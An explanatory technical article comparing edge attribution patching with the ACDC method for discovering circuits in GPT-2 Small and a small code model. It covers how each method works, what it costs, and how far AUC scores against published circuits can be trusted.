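# Edge attribution patching against ACDC: what a faster method showed about finding circuits in language models

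## Circuits, activation patching and ACDC

Edge attribution patching (EAP) and Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC) are methods for finding the parts of a language model that produce a particular behaviour. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) reported that EAP recovered published circuits better than ACDC overall, and on two of three tasks, using a small fraction of the computation. Arthur Conmy was also the first author of the ACDC paper, which had come out six months earlier. He and his co-authors recommended using both methods, running EAP first and then ACDC on what EAP had kept.

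Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers study the components of a trained neural network to work out what algorithms it runs. A circuit is a small part of a model's computational graph that should account for the model's behaviour on one task. Researchers found the early circuits in language models largely by hand, and ACDC was an attempt to automate the most tedious part of that work.

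### A transformer as a graph

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a shared channel that starts as the token's vector and runs through every layer. Components read from the stream and add their results back to it. Attention heads move information between token positions, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on each position separately. At the end, the model converts the stream at the last position into logits, one score for every possible next token, and then into probabilities.

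Components only add to the residual stream, so each component's input is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier components. This makes it natural to draw the model as a graph. The nodes are the attention heads, the MLP layers, the input and the output. An edge is one term of the sum, the contribution of one node's output to a later node's input. Edges can skip layers, so a head in the first layer has a direct edge to a head in the last. An experimenter can change a node's contribution to one later node while all other nodes still receive the original.

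GPT-2 Small, the model in two of the three tasks below, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP. That makes 156 components, but one of the graphs that the ACDC work used for this model has 32,923 edges. In that graph, each head has separate query, key and value inputs. The query and key together determine where the head attends, and the value determines what it copies. A head in the last layer can have edges from 144 earlier nodes to each of these inputs, or 432 edges in total.

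### Three tasks

The indirect object identification (IOI) task comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). A typical prompt reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". Their main task metric was the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. For a close variant of this sentence, *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the TransformerLens interpretability library, gives GPT-2 Small's logits as 18.09 for "Mary" and 15.35 for "John". These logits differ by 2.74 and correspond to probabilities of 70% and 4.5%. Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 over 100,000 IOI prompts.

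The circuit they published contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and a group that Wang and colleagues called name movers copies the remaining name to the output. Oddly, two heads in the circuit, called negative name movers, lower the score of the right name.

The Greater-Than task also uses GPT-2 Small. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave the model sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where only a two-digit ending above 32 makes sense. Their metric was the total probability of valid endings minus that of invalid ones, and GPT-2 Small averaged 81.7 percentage points. In their circuit, attention heads carry the start year to the end of the sentence, and the last four MLP layers raise the probability of later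 years.

The third task, Docstring, uses a much smaller model with four layers of attention heads and no MLP layers, trained on English and Python code. The prompt contains a function definition, `def f(self, files, obj, state, size, shape, option):`, followed by a documentation string that describes `state` and then `size`, and ends after the next `:param`. The model should continue with `shape`, the argument that follows `size` in the definition. The metric is again a logit difference, between the right argument name and the wrong ones.

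### Activation patching

Finding a circuit with activation patching requires two prompts. The clean prompt, which elicits the behaviour, is the IOI sentence about Mary and John. The corrupted prompt, "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", keeps the sentence structure but removes what the task depends on. No name repeats, so there is no indirect object to single out, and Mary and John no longer appear.

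1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save every internal value.
2. Run it on the clean prompt, but at one node or edge substitute the saved value from the corrupted run.
3. Let everything downstream recompute, and compare the Mary-minus-John logit difference with that of the untouched clean run.

If the difference drops, the model was relying on that node or edge to carry information about the names. Wang and colleagues ran this test on each head's direct contribution to the logits, averaging over many sentences. Patching the name movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, counting from zero), sharply lowered the logit difference. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, which is how they found the negative name movers.

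The test can only detect what differs between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several ways to corrupt an IOI sentence, each of which traces something different. Changing every name, as above, suits a search for all the relevant components. A narrower corruption keeps both names and changes only which one occurs twice. This finds components that help determine which name is the answer, but it misses those that only recognise that a name should come next, because they behave the same on both prompts and patching them has no effect.

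The results of patching also depend on its direction. Nanda's example in *Attribution Patching* inserts clean values into a corrupted run, which shows which activations are enough to restore the right answer. ACDC and EAP insert corrupted values into a clean run, which shows which activations break the behaviour when corrupted. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy case to show why the results can differ. If a later component needs the right signal from both heads A and B, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, so the corrupted-into-clean test finds both. If either head is enough by itself, corrupting one does nothing because the other still supplies the signal, and a researcher who patches one head at a time will conclude that neither matters.

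Real models contain such redundancy. When Wang and colleagues switched off all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named backup name movers, took over their role.

### How ACDC works

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) noticed that people who found circuits by hand had mostly followed the same routine. They chose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a metric, decided how finely to divide up the model, and then patched repeatedly, working back from the output. Hanna and colleagues, for example, patched the direct path from each of GPT-2 Small's 156 components to the logits, found that four MLP layers and one head mattered most, and then did the same for the components that fed those MLP layers. ACDC automates the patching and leaves the earlier choices to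 the researcher.

The program needs the model's graph G, a set of clean and corrupted prompts, and a threshold τ (tau). It keeps a working subgraph H, which starts as the whole of G.

1. Begin at the output node.
2. Take one edge that enters this node and remove it provisionally, by running the model on the clean prompts while that edge carries its value from the corrupted run. Call the resulting subgraph H′.
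3. Measure how far the model's next-token predictions now lie from those of the full model, using the KL divergence D.
4. If D(G‖H′) − D(G‖H) < τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
5. Go through the node's other incoming edges in the same way, then move to the next node towards the input, until no nodes remain.

The KL divergence between two distributions p and q is the sum of p(t) log(p(t)/q(t)) over all possible next tokens t. It is zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise, and ACDC averages it over the prompts. Conmy and colleagues preferred it to logit difference partly because a subgraph can have a larger logit difference than the full model. When an early version of ACDC maximised logit difference on IOI, the subgraph's value varied between 1.5 and 5.0 within a single run, and at the upper end the subgraph outperformed the full model on the task.

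ACDC tests each edge with all previously deleted edges still corrupted, rather than in an otherwise intact model. If, for illustration, the current subgraph has a divergence of 0.20, the threshold is 0.05, and removing an edge raises the divergence to 0.23, the increase is only 0.03. ACDC therefore deletes the edge and measures the next increase from 0.23. The threshold limits the damage from each deletion but not the total, so many small losses can add up.

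This also makes the order of testing matter. In the toy case where either of two heads is enough, ACDC tests one, finds that removing it doesn't hurt performance, and deletes it. The other head can no longer be replaced by the first, so removing it does hurt performance and ACDC keeps it. Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer with this structure, and ACDC recovered one of the two heads. Patching each head separately would miss both, but ACDC still finds only half of the mechanism, and the search order determines which half. By default, ACDC goes from later layers to earlier ones and from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones. Conmy and colleagues found one task, outside the three above, where a different order within each layer gave better results.

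### What a run costs

ACDC needs one forward pass (one run of the model) over the whole batch of prompts for each edge it tests. The batch was 50 sentences in the IOI experiments. GPT-2 Small has 32,923 edges by the count above, so a search can require many passes. Conmy and colleagues report that an IOI run finished in 8 minutes on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre graphics processor, but that run used a coarser graph, in which each head had one input instead of three. Some larger experiments, which kept more than a tenth of the edges, took several hours. The researchers did not expect circuits that large to be of much practical interest, but they needed the runs to compare methods across a full range of thresholds.

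ACDC takes several hours for one task in GPT-2 Small, which is tiny by the standards of deployed models, and it is hard to scale to larger ones. The number of passes grows with the number of edges, which grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, and each pass takes more compute in a bigger model. Syed and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that the number of passes grows exponentially with the number of nodes. The episode notes of The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast that interviewed Conmy about ACDC, correct a spoken slip on the same point to "quadratic in nodes".

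### What ACDC found, and what it missed

ACDC's headline result is on Greater-Than, where it kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small. All 68 belong to the circuit that Hanna and colleagues had found by hand, and they cover all five types of component in it. This is impressive evidence that ACDC leaves out irrelevant edges, but weaker evidence that it finds complete circuits. The hand-found circuit has 262 edges in the version that Conmy and colleagues coded, so ACDC returned about a quarter of it. The run used the task's own probability difference as its metric, with τ at 0.01585, although ACDC did better on Greater-Than with KL divergence over the whole range of thresholds.

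On IOI, the 8-minute run returned nine heads, all among the 26 in the published circuit. On Docstring, ACDC found a circuit with 34 edges, close to the 37 in the human version. It included head 1.0, which the original researchers had first left out and later added to improve their circuit's performance.

Conmy and colleagues acknowledged how much these results depend on the settings. With KL divergence on Docstring, lowering τ from 0.095 to 0.005 increased the circuit from 34 edges to 258, and the method provides no way to determine which of the two is the circuit. The choice of metric and replacement values also mattered. Logit difference worked well on Docstring but worse than KL divergence on IOI. With logit difference as the metric and the threshold unchanged, filling deleted edges with zeros instead of values from the corrupted prompt increased the Docstring circuit from 98 edges to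 177 and moved its predictions much further from the model's.

They also reported that ACDC can miss components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers in IOI. When ACDC maximises logit difference, removing one of these heads increases the score, so ACDC left them out at every threshold. KL divergence should do better, since it registers any departure from the model's predictions, including one that favours the right name. It did recover the negative name movers, but only at very small thresholds. At τ = 0.00398, ACDC kept 443 edges, and the resulting circuit also included a number of heads, such as 9.2 and 11.11, that Wang and colleagues had not found to be part of the circuit.

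## The case for edge attribution patching

ACDC is slow because it reruns the model for every edge it tests. Attribution patching avoids these reruns by using gradients to estimate their results. Nanda developed the technique at Anthropic with Chris Olah, Catherine Olsson, Nelson Elhage and Tristan Hume, and recommended it as a quick way to generate hypotheses that researchers would then check more rigorously. Nanda's post on the technique already included a formula for edges and results from trying it on the IOI circuit. It also mentioned ACDC, then still in development, as a project that attribution patching might help.

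### From heads to edges

Syed and Rager first combined the two ideas at a hackathon run by ARENA, a training programme in AI safety. Conmy supervised the project, which won first prize. Its page, *arena hackathon attribution patching*, by the GitHub users lucyfarnik, Aaquib111 and canrager, describes a prototype that scored whole attention heads. The prototype picked out the important heads for IOI in 4.1 seconds on an NVIDIA A10, while ACDC had needed 8 minutes on the more powerful A100. At the strictest threshold reported, it returned 15 heads, all among the 26 in the published circuit. At the loosest, it returned 33, of which 18 were in the circuit.

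Conmy then advised scoring edges instead of nodes, and Syed found that this version outperformed ACDC. The change mattered because ACDC with KL divergence had already outperformed gradient scores for nodes on IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring. In that comparison, Conmy and colleagues used the Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP), an older method for deciding which heads can be removed from a model, as a baseline. They adapted it to corrupted activations, which made it equivalent to attribution patching on nodes, apart from the sign and a rescaling within each layer.

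With node scores, researchers can only keep or drop a head together with all its connections to other kept nodes, and many of those connections may do nothing for the task. Edge scores let them keep a head's input from one earlier head and drop its inputs from a hundred others. Nanda also expected the gradient estimate to be more accurate for edges, since patching one edge changes the model less than patching a whole node.

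### Deriving the score

Let L be the task metric on the clean prompt, and let e be the vector that one edge carries. Attribution patching estimates how much L would change if activation patching replaced e's clean value with its corrupted one. It uses a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats L as a straight-line function of e:

L(e_corrupted) ≈ L(e_clean) + (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

The gradient ∂L/∂e, taken at the clean value, gives the rate at which the metric changes as each coordinate of e increases. The dot product of this gradient and the difference between the corrupted and clean values is the predicted change in the metric. Syed and colleagues call this the attribution score. EAP averages the score over many pairs of prompts, sorts the edges by its absolute value, and keeps the top k.

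Computing a separate gradient for each of 32,923 edges would save nothing. But a node's input is the sum of its incoming edges, so adding a small amount to any one of them changes the input by exactly that amount. All edges into a node v therefore have the same gradient, which is the gradient of the metric with respect to v's input. For an edge from node u, whose output is z_u, the score becomes:

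score(u→v) = (z_u,corrupted − z_u,clean) · ∂L/∂(input of v)

A single backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, produces this gradient for every node in the model. The same pass also produces the three gradients for each attention head's query, key and value inputs.

Edge attribution patching requires the gradient with respect to node v's own input, not the residual stream at that point. The stream also feeds every later node, so its gradient mixes all their effects. Nanda suggests picturing a copy of the stream that feeds only v.

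Suppose, for illustration, that the residual stream has only three dimensions and that head A feeds a later head B. A's output is (2, 0, 1) on the clean prompt and (0, 1, 1) on the corrupted one, a difference of (−2, 1, 0). The gradient of the logit difference at B's input is (0.5, −0.2, 0.3). The score of the edge is then:

(−2 × 0.5) + (1 × −0.2) + (0 × 0.3) = −1.2

EAP therefore predicts that corrupting this edge would lower the logit difference by 1.2. Suppose a third head, C, also feeds B, and its output changes by (0, −1, 2) between the two prompts. The same gradient gives a score of 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so corrupting the edge from C should raise the logit difference. EAP ranks the edge from A above the edge from C because 1.2 is larger than 0.8, but it may well keep both.

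If actually patching the edge from A lowered the logit difference by only 0.7, the estimate would be 0.5 too large. The gradient measures how fast the metric changes near the clean value, and the estimate assumes that this rate stays constant all the way to the corrupted value.

### Three passes instead of thousands

EAP needs two forward passes, one on the corrupted prompts and one on the clean prompts, plus one backward pass on the clean prompts. Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the total is roughly four forward passes. ACDC needs one forward pass per edge, up to 32,923 for GPT-2 Small and up to 1,377 for the small Docstring model. By this count, a full ACDC search takes about 8,000 times as much compute as EAP on GPT-2 Small and about 340 times as much on the Docstring model.

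The gap widens in larger models. ACDC's computation grows linearly with the number of edges, as *SafeSeek* (2026) also notes, so doubling the nodes, which about quadruples the edges, also about quadruples the passes. Syed and colleagues had mistakenly claimed that the growth was exponential, but they removed the claim from the version they published at the BlackboxNLP workshop in November 2024. EAP also scores every edge, so some of its work grows quadratically with the number of nodes too. But each score is only a dot product, and a program can compute them together as a matrix multiplication.

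Once EAP has ranked the edges, a researcher can also try different circuit sizes, such as the top 50 or the top 500 edges, without running the model again. By contrast, ACDC has to repeat its search for each new threshold.

### The comparison with ACDC

Syed and colleagues tested EAP on IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring, using the circuits published by human researchers as the reference. For each method, they varied the circuit size and plotted the share of reference edges the method found (the true-positive rate) against the share of other edges it wrongly included (the false-positive rate). The area under this curve (AUC) is 1 for a perfect method and 0.5 for guessing.

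They ran ACDC twice on each task, once with KL divergence and once with the task metric, while EAP used only the task metric. EAP had the highest AUC on IOI and Greater-Than, and ACDC with KL divergence had the highest on Docstring.

Including KL divergence made this a much harder test for EAP. In the ACDC paper, switching from KL divergence to the task metric lowered ACDC's AUC from 0.869 to 0.589 on IOI, and from 0.853 to 0.461 on Greater-Than, which is worse than guessing. With the task metric, even HISP, an older method that scores nodes, beat ACDC on both tasks, with AUCs of 0.836 and 0.706. EAP also beat ACDC when ACDC used KL divergence, the metric that suited it best.

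The abstract makes the broader claim that EAP outperforms all existing methods. The 2023 paper doesn't directly compare EAP with HISP or with Subnetwork Probing, a method that learns by gradient descent which components to keep. It relies instead on earlier results in which ACDC outperformed both.

EAP's scores varied more widely among edges in the reference circuit than among edges outside it. On IOI, the standard deviation was 0.140 inside the circuit and 0.008 outside, a ratio of about 17. Of the roughly 32,000 edges outside the circuit, only six scored above 0.25 or below −0.25. The ratio was about 12 on Greater-Than and only about 4 on Docstring, which fits the results, since Docstring was the task that EAP lost.

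EAP is also better at finding IOI's negative name movers, which ACDC tended to miss. It ranks edges by absolute score, so it can keep an edge whether corrupting it helps or hurts. Edges from the negative name movers scored +0.31 on average, and edges from the ordinary name movers scored −0.09. The IOI circuit that Syed and colleagues display includes both negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10.

Later comparisons also found EAP to be fast, but their accuracy results differ. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) introduces a competing method and compares it with EAP and ACDC at the level of nodes. ACDC often took hours without achieving a better AUC, while EAP was about as fast as the new method and slightly less accurate on IOI and Greater-Than.

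*PAHQ* (2025), which proposes a faster way of running ACDC, reports the opposite result on IOI. With the task metric, ACDC had an AUC of 0.97 and EAP had 0.70. ACDC also led on Docstring, 0.94 to 0.83, while EAP was slightly ahead on Greater-Than, 0.89 to 0.87. The IOI figure for ACDC is far above the 0.589 that Conmy and colleagues reported with the same metric, so the two set-ups must differ in some way that greatly affects the score.

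### Why EAP cannot use KL divergence

EAP had to use the task metric instead of KL divergence. In the clean run nothing has changed, so the KL divergence from the original model is zero, which is its minimum because it can't be negative. The gradient at a minimum is zero, so every edge would get a score of zero, however important it is.

The function x² has the same property at x = 0. Moving x from 0 to 3 raises the function from 0 to 9, but its slope at 0 is zero, so a straight-line estimate predicts no change. ACDC doesn't have this problem because it makes the change and measures the result.

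This limits where researchers can use EAP, because a logit difference requires someone to specify right and wrong answers in advance, while KL divergence works for any prediction task. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, avoid the problem with a variant called EAP-IG, which averages gradients taken at several points between the corrupted and the clean input.

### How accurate the scores are

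Syed and colleagues checked whether EAP does well because its estimates are accurate. They used Docstring, where the model is small enough to patch every edge and measure its effect directly. The correlation between the measured effects and the EAP scores was surprisingly weak, with an R² of 0.27, which means that a straight-line fit to the scores accounts for only 27% of the variation in the measured effects.

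The largest errors came from edges that start at the model's embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens and their positions. Syed and colleagues examined the edges into the key inputs of attention heads 1.4, 3.0 and 3.6. They moved each edge gradually from its clean value to its corrupted value and measured the logit difference along the way. The logit difference rose steeply at first and then levelled off, so a straight line following the initial slope ended much too high. They suggest that a blend of two embeddings is an abnormal input for the model because it matches no real token. Nanda had predicted that attribution patching would work badly at the embeddings for much the same reason.

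The line of best fit was y = 0.531x − 0.049, where x is the EAP score and y the measured effect. Syed and colleagues concluded from the slope that EAP makes effects look about twice as large as they are. That reading is too simple. The slope of a fitted line depends on the correlation between the two sets of scores as well as on their relative spread:

slope = correlation × (spread of measured effects ÷ spread of EAP scores)

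The correlation is the square root of 0.27, or about 0.52. Dividing 0.531 by 0.52 gives 1.02, so the measured effects and the EAP scores have almost the same spread. If EAP had doubled every effect, its scores would have twice the spread, and the points would lie on a line with an R² of 1.

Predicting EAP scores from measured effects gives a slope of 0.27 ÷ 0.531, or about 0.51. If the original slope meant that EAP exaggerates effects twofold, this one would mean that activation patching exaggerates EAP's scores twofold, and both cannot be true. When two measures agree only loosely, an extreme value on one tends to go with a less extreme value on the other. Edges with high EAP scores have real effects about half that size on average, but edges with large real effects also tend to have EAP scores about half that size, so halving all the scores would not correct them.

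*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues that EAP can find circuits well despite its inaccurate scores because the ranking of the edges matters more than the size of their scores. EAP does use the scores only to sort the edges when it selects a circuit. But the weak correlation comes from Docstring, the one task that EAP lost. Syed and colleagues could not feasibly run the same check on IOI and Greater-Than, where EAP won, and EAP's estimates may be better there. In his own experiments on IOI, Nanda found that attribution patching approximated the effects of attention heads well but did badly on whole residual streams and on the first MLP layer, which in GPT-2 Small seems to work partly as an extension of the embeddings.

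Nanda also points out that an inaccurate estimate can sometimes be more useful than an accurate one. When a name mover in IOI fails, backup heads take over, so patching the name mover may barely change the output. A gradient measures the effect of the start of the change, before the backups have fully compensated, so it can still identify the components involved. The hackathon prototype gives a reason not to rely on this, since it missed eight heads of the published circuit at its loosest reported threshold, and five of them were backup name movers.

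### Running EAP first and ACDC second

Since EAP overestimated the importance of some edges, Syed and colleagues tried using ACDC to remove the ones that didn't belong. They ran EAP on Docstring, then ran ACDC on the subgraph that EAP had kept, varying the two thresholds independently. The combination recovered the reference circuit better than EAP alone, and they recommended running the methods in this order in future work.

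The evidence for running EAP before ACDC comes from one task, where the combination was compared only with EAP. ACDC with KL divergence had already beaten EAP on Docstring, so an improvement over EAP does not show that the combination also beats ACDC. The stronger argument for the combination is that it needs less compute than ACDC alone. If EAP reduces GPT-2 Small's graph from 32,923 edges to 1,000, ACDC has at most 1,000 edges left to test, and the search needs about a thirty-third of the passes. ACDC can then use KL divergence, and it tests each edge with the previously deleted ones still corrupted, so it accounts for interactions that EAP misses by scoring edges separately.

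Other researchers have adopted the same order. In *AtP*, a Google DeepMind study, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) propose using attribution patching as a filter before activation patching. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) likewise combines fast attribution with a slower pruning method.

In a two-step search, the most harmful error in EAP is a low score for an important edge, because ACDC can delete an unimportant edge that EAP kept but never restores one that EAP dropped. Nanda considered such false negatives much more harmful than false positives for this reason, and gradients can produce them. If an attention weight is already close to 0 or 1, for example, a small change in the head's input barely changes the weight, so the gradient is near zero even when a larger change would have a big effect. Kramár and colleagues identified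 two classes of failure that lead to false negatives, modified attribution patching to reduce both, and provided a way to bound the probability that any remain. The simplest precaution is to keep more edges after EAP, though ACDC then has more to test.

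## Whether matching published circuits shows which method is better

The main evidence for EAP is its AUC scores. The strength of this evidence depends on what AUC measures and how good the published circuits are.

### What AUC rewards

EAP ranks edges, so its AUC is the probability that it ranks a random edge from the reference circuit above a random edge from outside it.

This calculation ignores how many edges are inside the circuit and how many are outside it, which is a problem when one group is tiny. The IOI reference circuit, as Conmy and colleagues coded it, has 1,041 of GPT-2 Small's 32,923 edges, or about 3%. A method that finds 80% of the circuit's edges and wrongly includes only 5% of the others would return 833 correct edges and 1,594 wrong ones, so about two thirds of its edges would be wrong. The Greater-Than circuit has only 262 edges, so the same rates would give 210 correct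 edges and 1,633 wrong ones.

A method that finds 80% of the IOI circuit must keep its false-positive rate below about 2.6% for at least half of the edges it selects to be correct. That range can add at most 0.026 to the AUC. Circuits with up to a tenth of the model's edges cover only about a tenth of the false-positive axis, so most of the AUC comes from larger circuits, which Conmy and colleagues didn't expect to matter much in practice.

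AUC can even be higher for the less useful of two methods. Suppose method A finds 60% of the IOI circuit by the time it has included 1% of the edges outside it, then improves slowly and finds the last circuit edges only when it has included every edge. Method B has found just 10% of the circuit at the 1% mark, but all of it at the 20% mark. With straight lines between these points, the AUC is 0.795 for A and 0.905 for B. Yet at the 1% mark, A returns 625 correct edges and 319 wrong ones, while B returns 104 correct edges, also with 319 wrong ones. By the time B has found the whole circuit, it has included 6,376 wrong edges.

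Precision, the share of returned edges that are right, would show this difference, but Syed and colleagues compared EAP and ACDC by AUC. For the combination of the two methods they also used Youden's J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Like AUC, J ignores how many edges are inside the published circuit and how many are outside it. The circuit above with 833 right edges and 1,594 wrong ones would have a J of 0.75 out of a possible 1. EAP gave high scores to very few edges outside the IOI circuit, which is direct evidence that it does well at the top of its ranking there, though the AUC alone doesn't establish this.

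### Errors in the reference circuits

Conmy and colleagues thought that the published circuits probably included edges that don't matter and missed some that do, and that this limited what anyone could conclude from matching them. Syed and colleagues made the same point and added that researchers can't use this test on tasks that nobody yet understands.

The edges are an especially weak part of the answer key, because the original researchers mostly hadn't tested them one by one. Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as groups of heads that feed other groups. To turn this into a list of edges, Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one group to every head in the next. If one group has four heads and the next has three, the key contains all twelve edges between them, whether or not each one carries anything useful. They also added all the connections between the MLP layers and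 the circuit's heads. For Greater-Than, they included only some of the early connections the original researchers had described, since all of them would have made up more than half of the circuit. The 37 Docstring edges were those the circuit's discoverers had guessed were most important, without software to test them.

Researchers have also questioned which nodes belong in the published circuits. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, replaced GPT-2 Small's nodes one at a time on 10,000 IOI prompts and counted how often the model's answer changed. The median rate was 1.4% for nodes in the published circuit and 0.8% for nodes outside it, and some nodes outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside. This doesn't prove that the circuit is wrong, because replacing one head can be expected to have little effect when other heads can take over its role. But replacing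 the first MLP layer, which Wang and colleagues had not studied, changed the answer 99.9% of the time. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* (2024) also reports that the IOI and Docstring circuits are much less faithful to their models than their discoverers had claimed.

Whether such errors could change the ranking of the methods depends on what kind of errors they are. Let α be the share of edges in the answer key that don't belong there, and β the share of edges outside it that do. If the mistakes have nothing to do with how a method ranks edges, then:

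measured AUC − 0.5 = (1 − α − β) × (true AUC − 0.5)

With α at 0.3 and β at 0.01, a method with a true AUC of 0.90 would score 0.776, and one with a true AUC of 0.80 would score 0.707. The gap would shrink from 0.10 to 0.069, but the better method would still score higher.

Systematic errors in a published circuit matter more than random ones, because they can favour one method. A circuit that connects whole groups of heads to each other rewards a method that keeps all the edges between important heads, and penalises one that removes superfluous edges, as ACDC is designed to do. If two heads do the same job and the published circuit includes both, ACDC may keep only one, preserve the model's output, and still be marked down for missing the other. A correct discovery can also count as a mistake. Head 1.0, which ACDC found on Docstring, would be a false positive against the eight-head circuit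 that the original researchers tested before they added that head.

### The gradient baseline

HISP, the gradient baseline in the ACDC paper, is essentially attribution patching on nodes, so how well it performed affects how surprising EAP's success was.

In the third version of the paper, dated 7 October 2023, HISP's edge AUCs with the task metric were only 0.177 on Docstring, 0.275 on Greater-Than and 0.227 on IOI. Ranking edges at random would score about 0.5, so scores this far below that are a reason to suspect an error. The fourth version, dated 28 October, came with a note about a bug fix, and the three scores rose to 0.821, 0.706 and 0.836.

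The EAP paper appeared between these two versions. When Syed and colleagues wrote that ACDC had outperformed HISP, the latest figures put HISP below chance on all three tasks. The corrected results, which also include Subnetwork Probing (SP), are more mixed:

| Metric and unit | Task | ACDC | HISP | SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task metric, edges | Docstring | 0.972 | 0.821 | 0.942 |
| Task metric, edges | Greater-Than | 0.461 | 0.706 | 0.812 |
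| Task metric, edges | IOI | 0.589 | 0.836 | 0.707 |
| KL divergence, edges | Docstring | 0.982 | 0.805 | 0.937 |
| KL divergence, edges | Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.693 | 0.806 |
| KL divergence, edges | IOI | 0.869 | 0.789 | 0.823 |
| Task metric, nodes | Docstring | 0.938 | 0.889 | 0.941 |
| Task metric, nodes | Greater-Than | 0.766 | 0.631 | 0.811 |
| Task metric, nodes | IOI | 0.777 | 0.728 | 0.797 |

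When ACDC used the task metric, HISP beat it on Greater-Than and IOI, the same two tasks that EAP later won. The only surprise in EAP's success was therefore that it also beat ACDC on those tasks when ACDC used KL divergence.

The corrected results also allow a check of the claim that EAP outperforms all earlier methods. On IOI and Greater-Than, ACDC with KL divergence scored higher than HISP and SP did with either metric, and EAP scored higher than ACDC. EAP therefore probably beats all three on those tasks, if the set-ups match. This reasoning doesn't apply to Docstring, where EAP scored lower than ACDC and may have scored lower than SP too. PAHQ later measured 0.83 for EAP on Docstring, well below SP's 0.942, though the two figures come from different experiments.

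In the last three rows of the table, Conmy and colleagues counted nodes instead of edges, and ACDC beat HISP on all three tasks, which makes a simple ranking difficult. On Greater-Than, ACDC's score rose from worse than guessing to 0.766. The way they built the answer key may explain much of this. The key connects every head in one group to every head in the next, and HISP similarly keeps every edge between the nodes it keeps. ACDC can find the right heads but drop many of the edges between them, which lowers its score far more when edges are counted.

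HISP's scores with KL divergence are also hard to interpret. Like EAP, HISP takes its gradient on the clean prompt, so every component should score zero, but HISP reached 0.805 on Docstring. ACDC's lead over SP is better evidence for ACDC, and it was between 0.045 and 0.047 on every task.

### The defence of ACDC

Two arguments for ACDC are that it works with KL divergence and that it tests edges in combination. The first is an advantage mainly over plain EAP, because EAP-IG computes gradients at points other than the clean input, and those gradients needn't be zero.

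The second is harder to answer because EAP-IG still scores every edge separately. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), which introduces a rival method, points out the same weakness in EAP. But a comparison with published circuits may not show the benefit of ACDC's testing edges in combination if those circuits contain redundant edges that ACDC rightly removes.

Conmy and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't require a known circuit for comparison. They scrambled a small model's weights so that it could no longer do its task, then searched it for circuits. Any circuit that seemed to work had to be spurious. HISP and SP were somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding such circuits, but Conmy and colleagues reported this for HISP only when it replaced activations with zeros. EAP uses corrupted values instead, so the result is only weak evidence against it.

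### Models with known circuits

A better test would use models whose circuits are known for certain. Tracr, a tool from Google DeepMind, produces such models by compiling short programs into transformer weights. Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on two of them. It recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced deleted edges with zeros, but its AUCs were only 0.679 and 0.200 when it used corrupted values instead. Compiled models also differ greatly from trained ones, because most of their weights and activations are zero.

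InterpBench, the benchmark that Gupta and colleagues built, is an attempt to get both realistic weights and a known answer. It has 86 small transformers, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit. The programs do things like spotting spam keywords or removing consecutive duplicates. For each one, the researchers trained a new transformer with three goals:

1. It must give the right answers on ordinary inputs.
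2. When they replace the value of a node in the intended circuit with its value from another input, the output must change as it would in the original program.
3. When they do the same to a node outside the circuit, the output must stay the same.

They added the third goal to an existing training method. Without it, nodes outside the intended circuit still affected the output. The resulting weights look much more like those of an ordinary trained model than Tracr's do.

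They then compared five methods by edge AUC on 16 of the models. Plain EAP came last. The table gives the probability that the first method scores higher than the second when each score comes from a randomly chosen model, so 0.5 would mean no difference:

| Comparison | Probability that the first scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC and EAP | 0.910 | 0.00006 |
| EAP-IG and EAP | 0.889 | 0.0006 |
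| SP on edges and EAP | 0.887 | 0.00003 |
| SP on nodes and EAP | 0.844 | 0.0002 |
| ACDC and SP on nodes | 0.742 | 0.0004 |
| ACDC and EAP-IG | 0.555 | 0.099 |
| ACDC and SP on edges | 0.541 | 0.028 |

Gupta and colleagues concluded that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, which slightly overstates the result because 16 models may be too few to detect a modest difference. ACDC's estimated advantage over EAP-IG is slightly larger than its statistically significant advantage over SP on edges. Both advantages are small, and far smaller than the gap between ACDC and plain EAP.

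This result is the opposite of what the published circuits suggested, and the answer key is much more reliable. But it isn't enough to conclude that EAP is a bad method. EAP relies on gradients, and Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained each model until it passed every intervention test.

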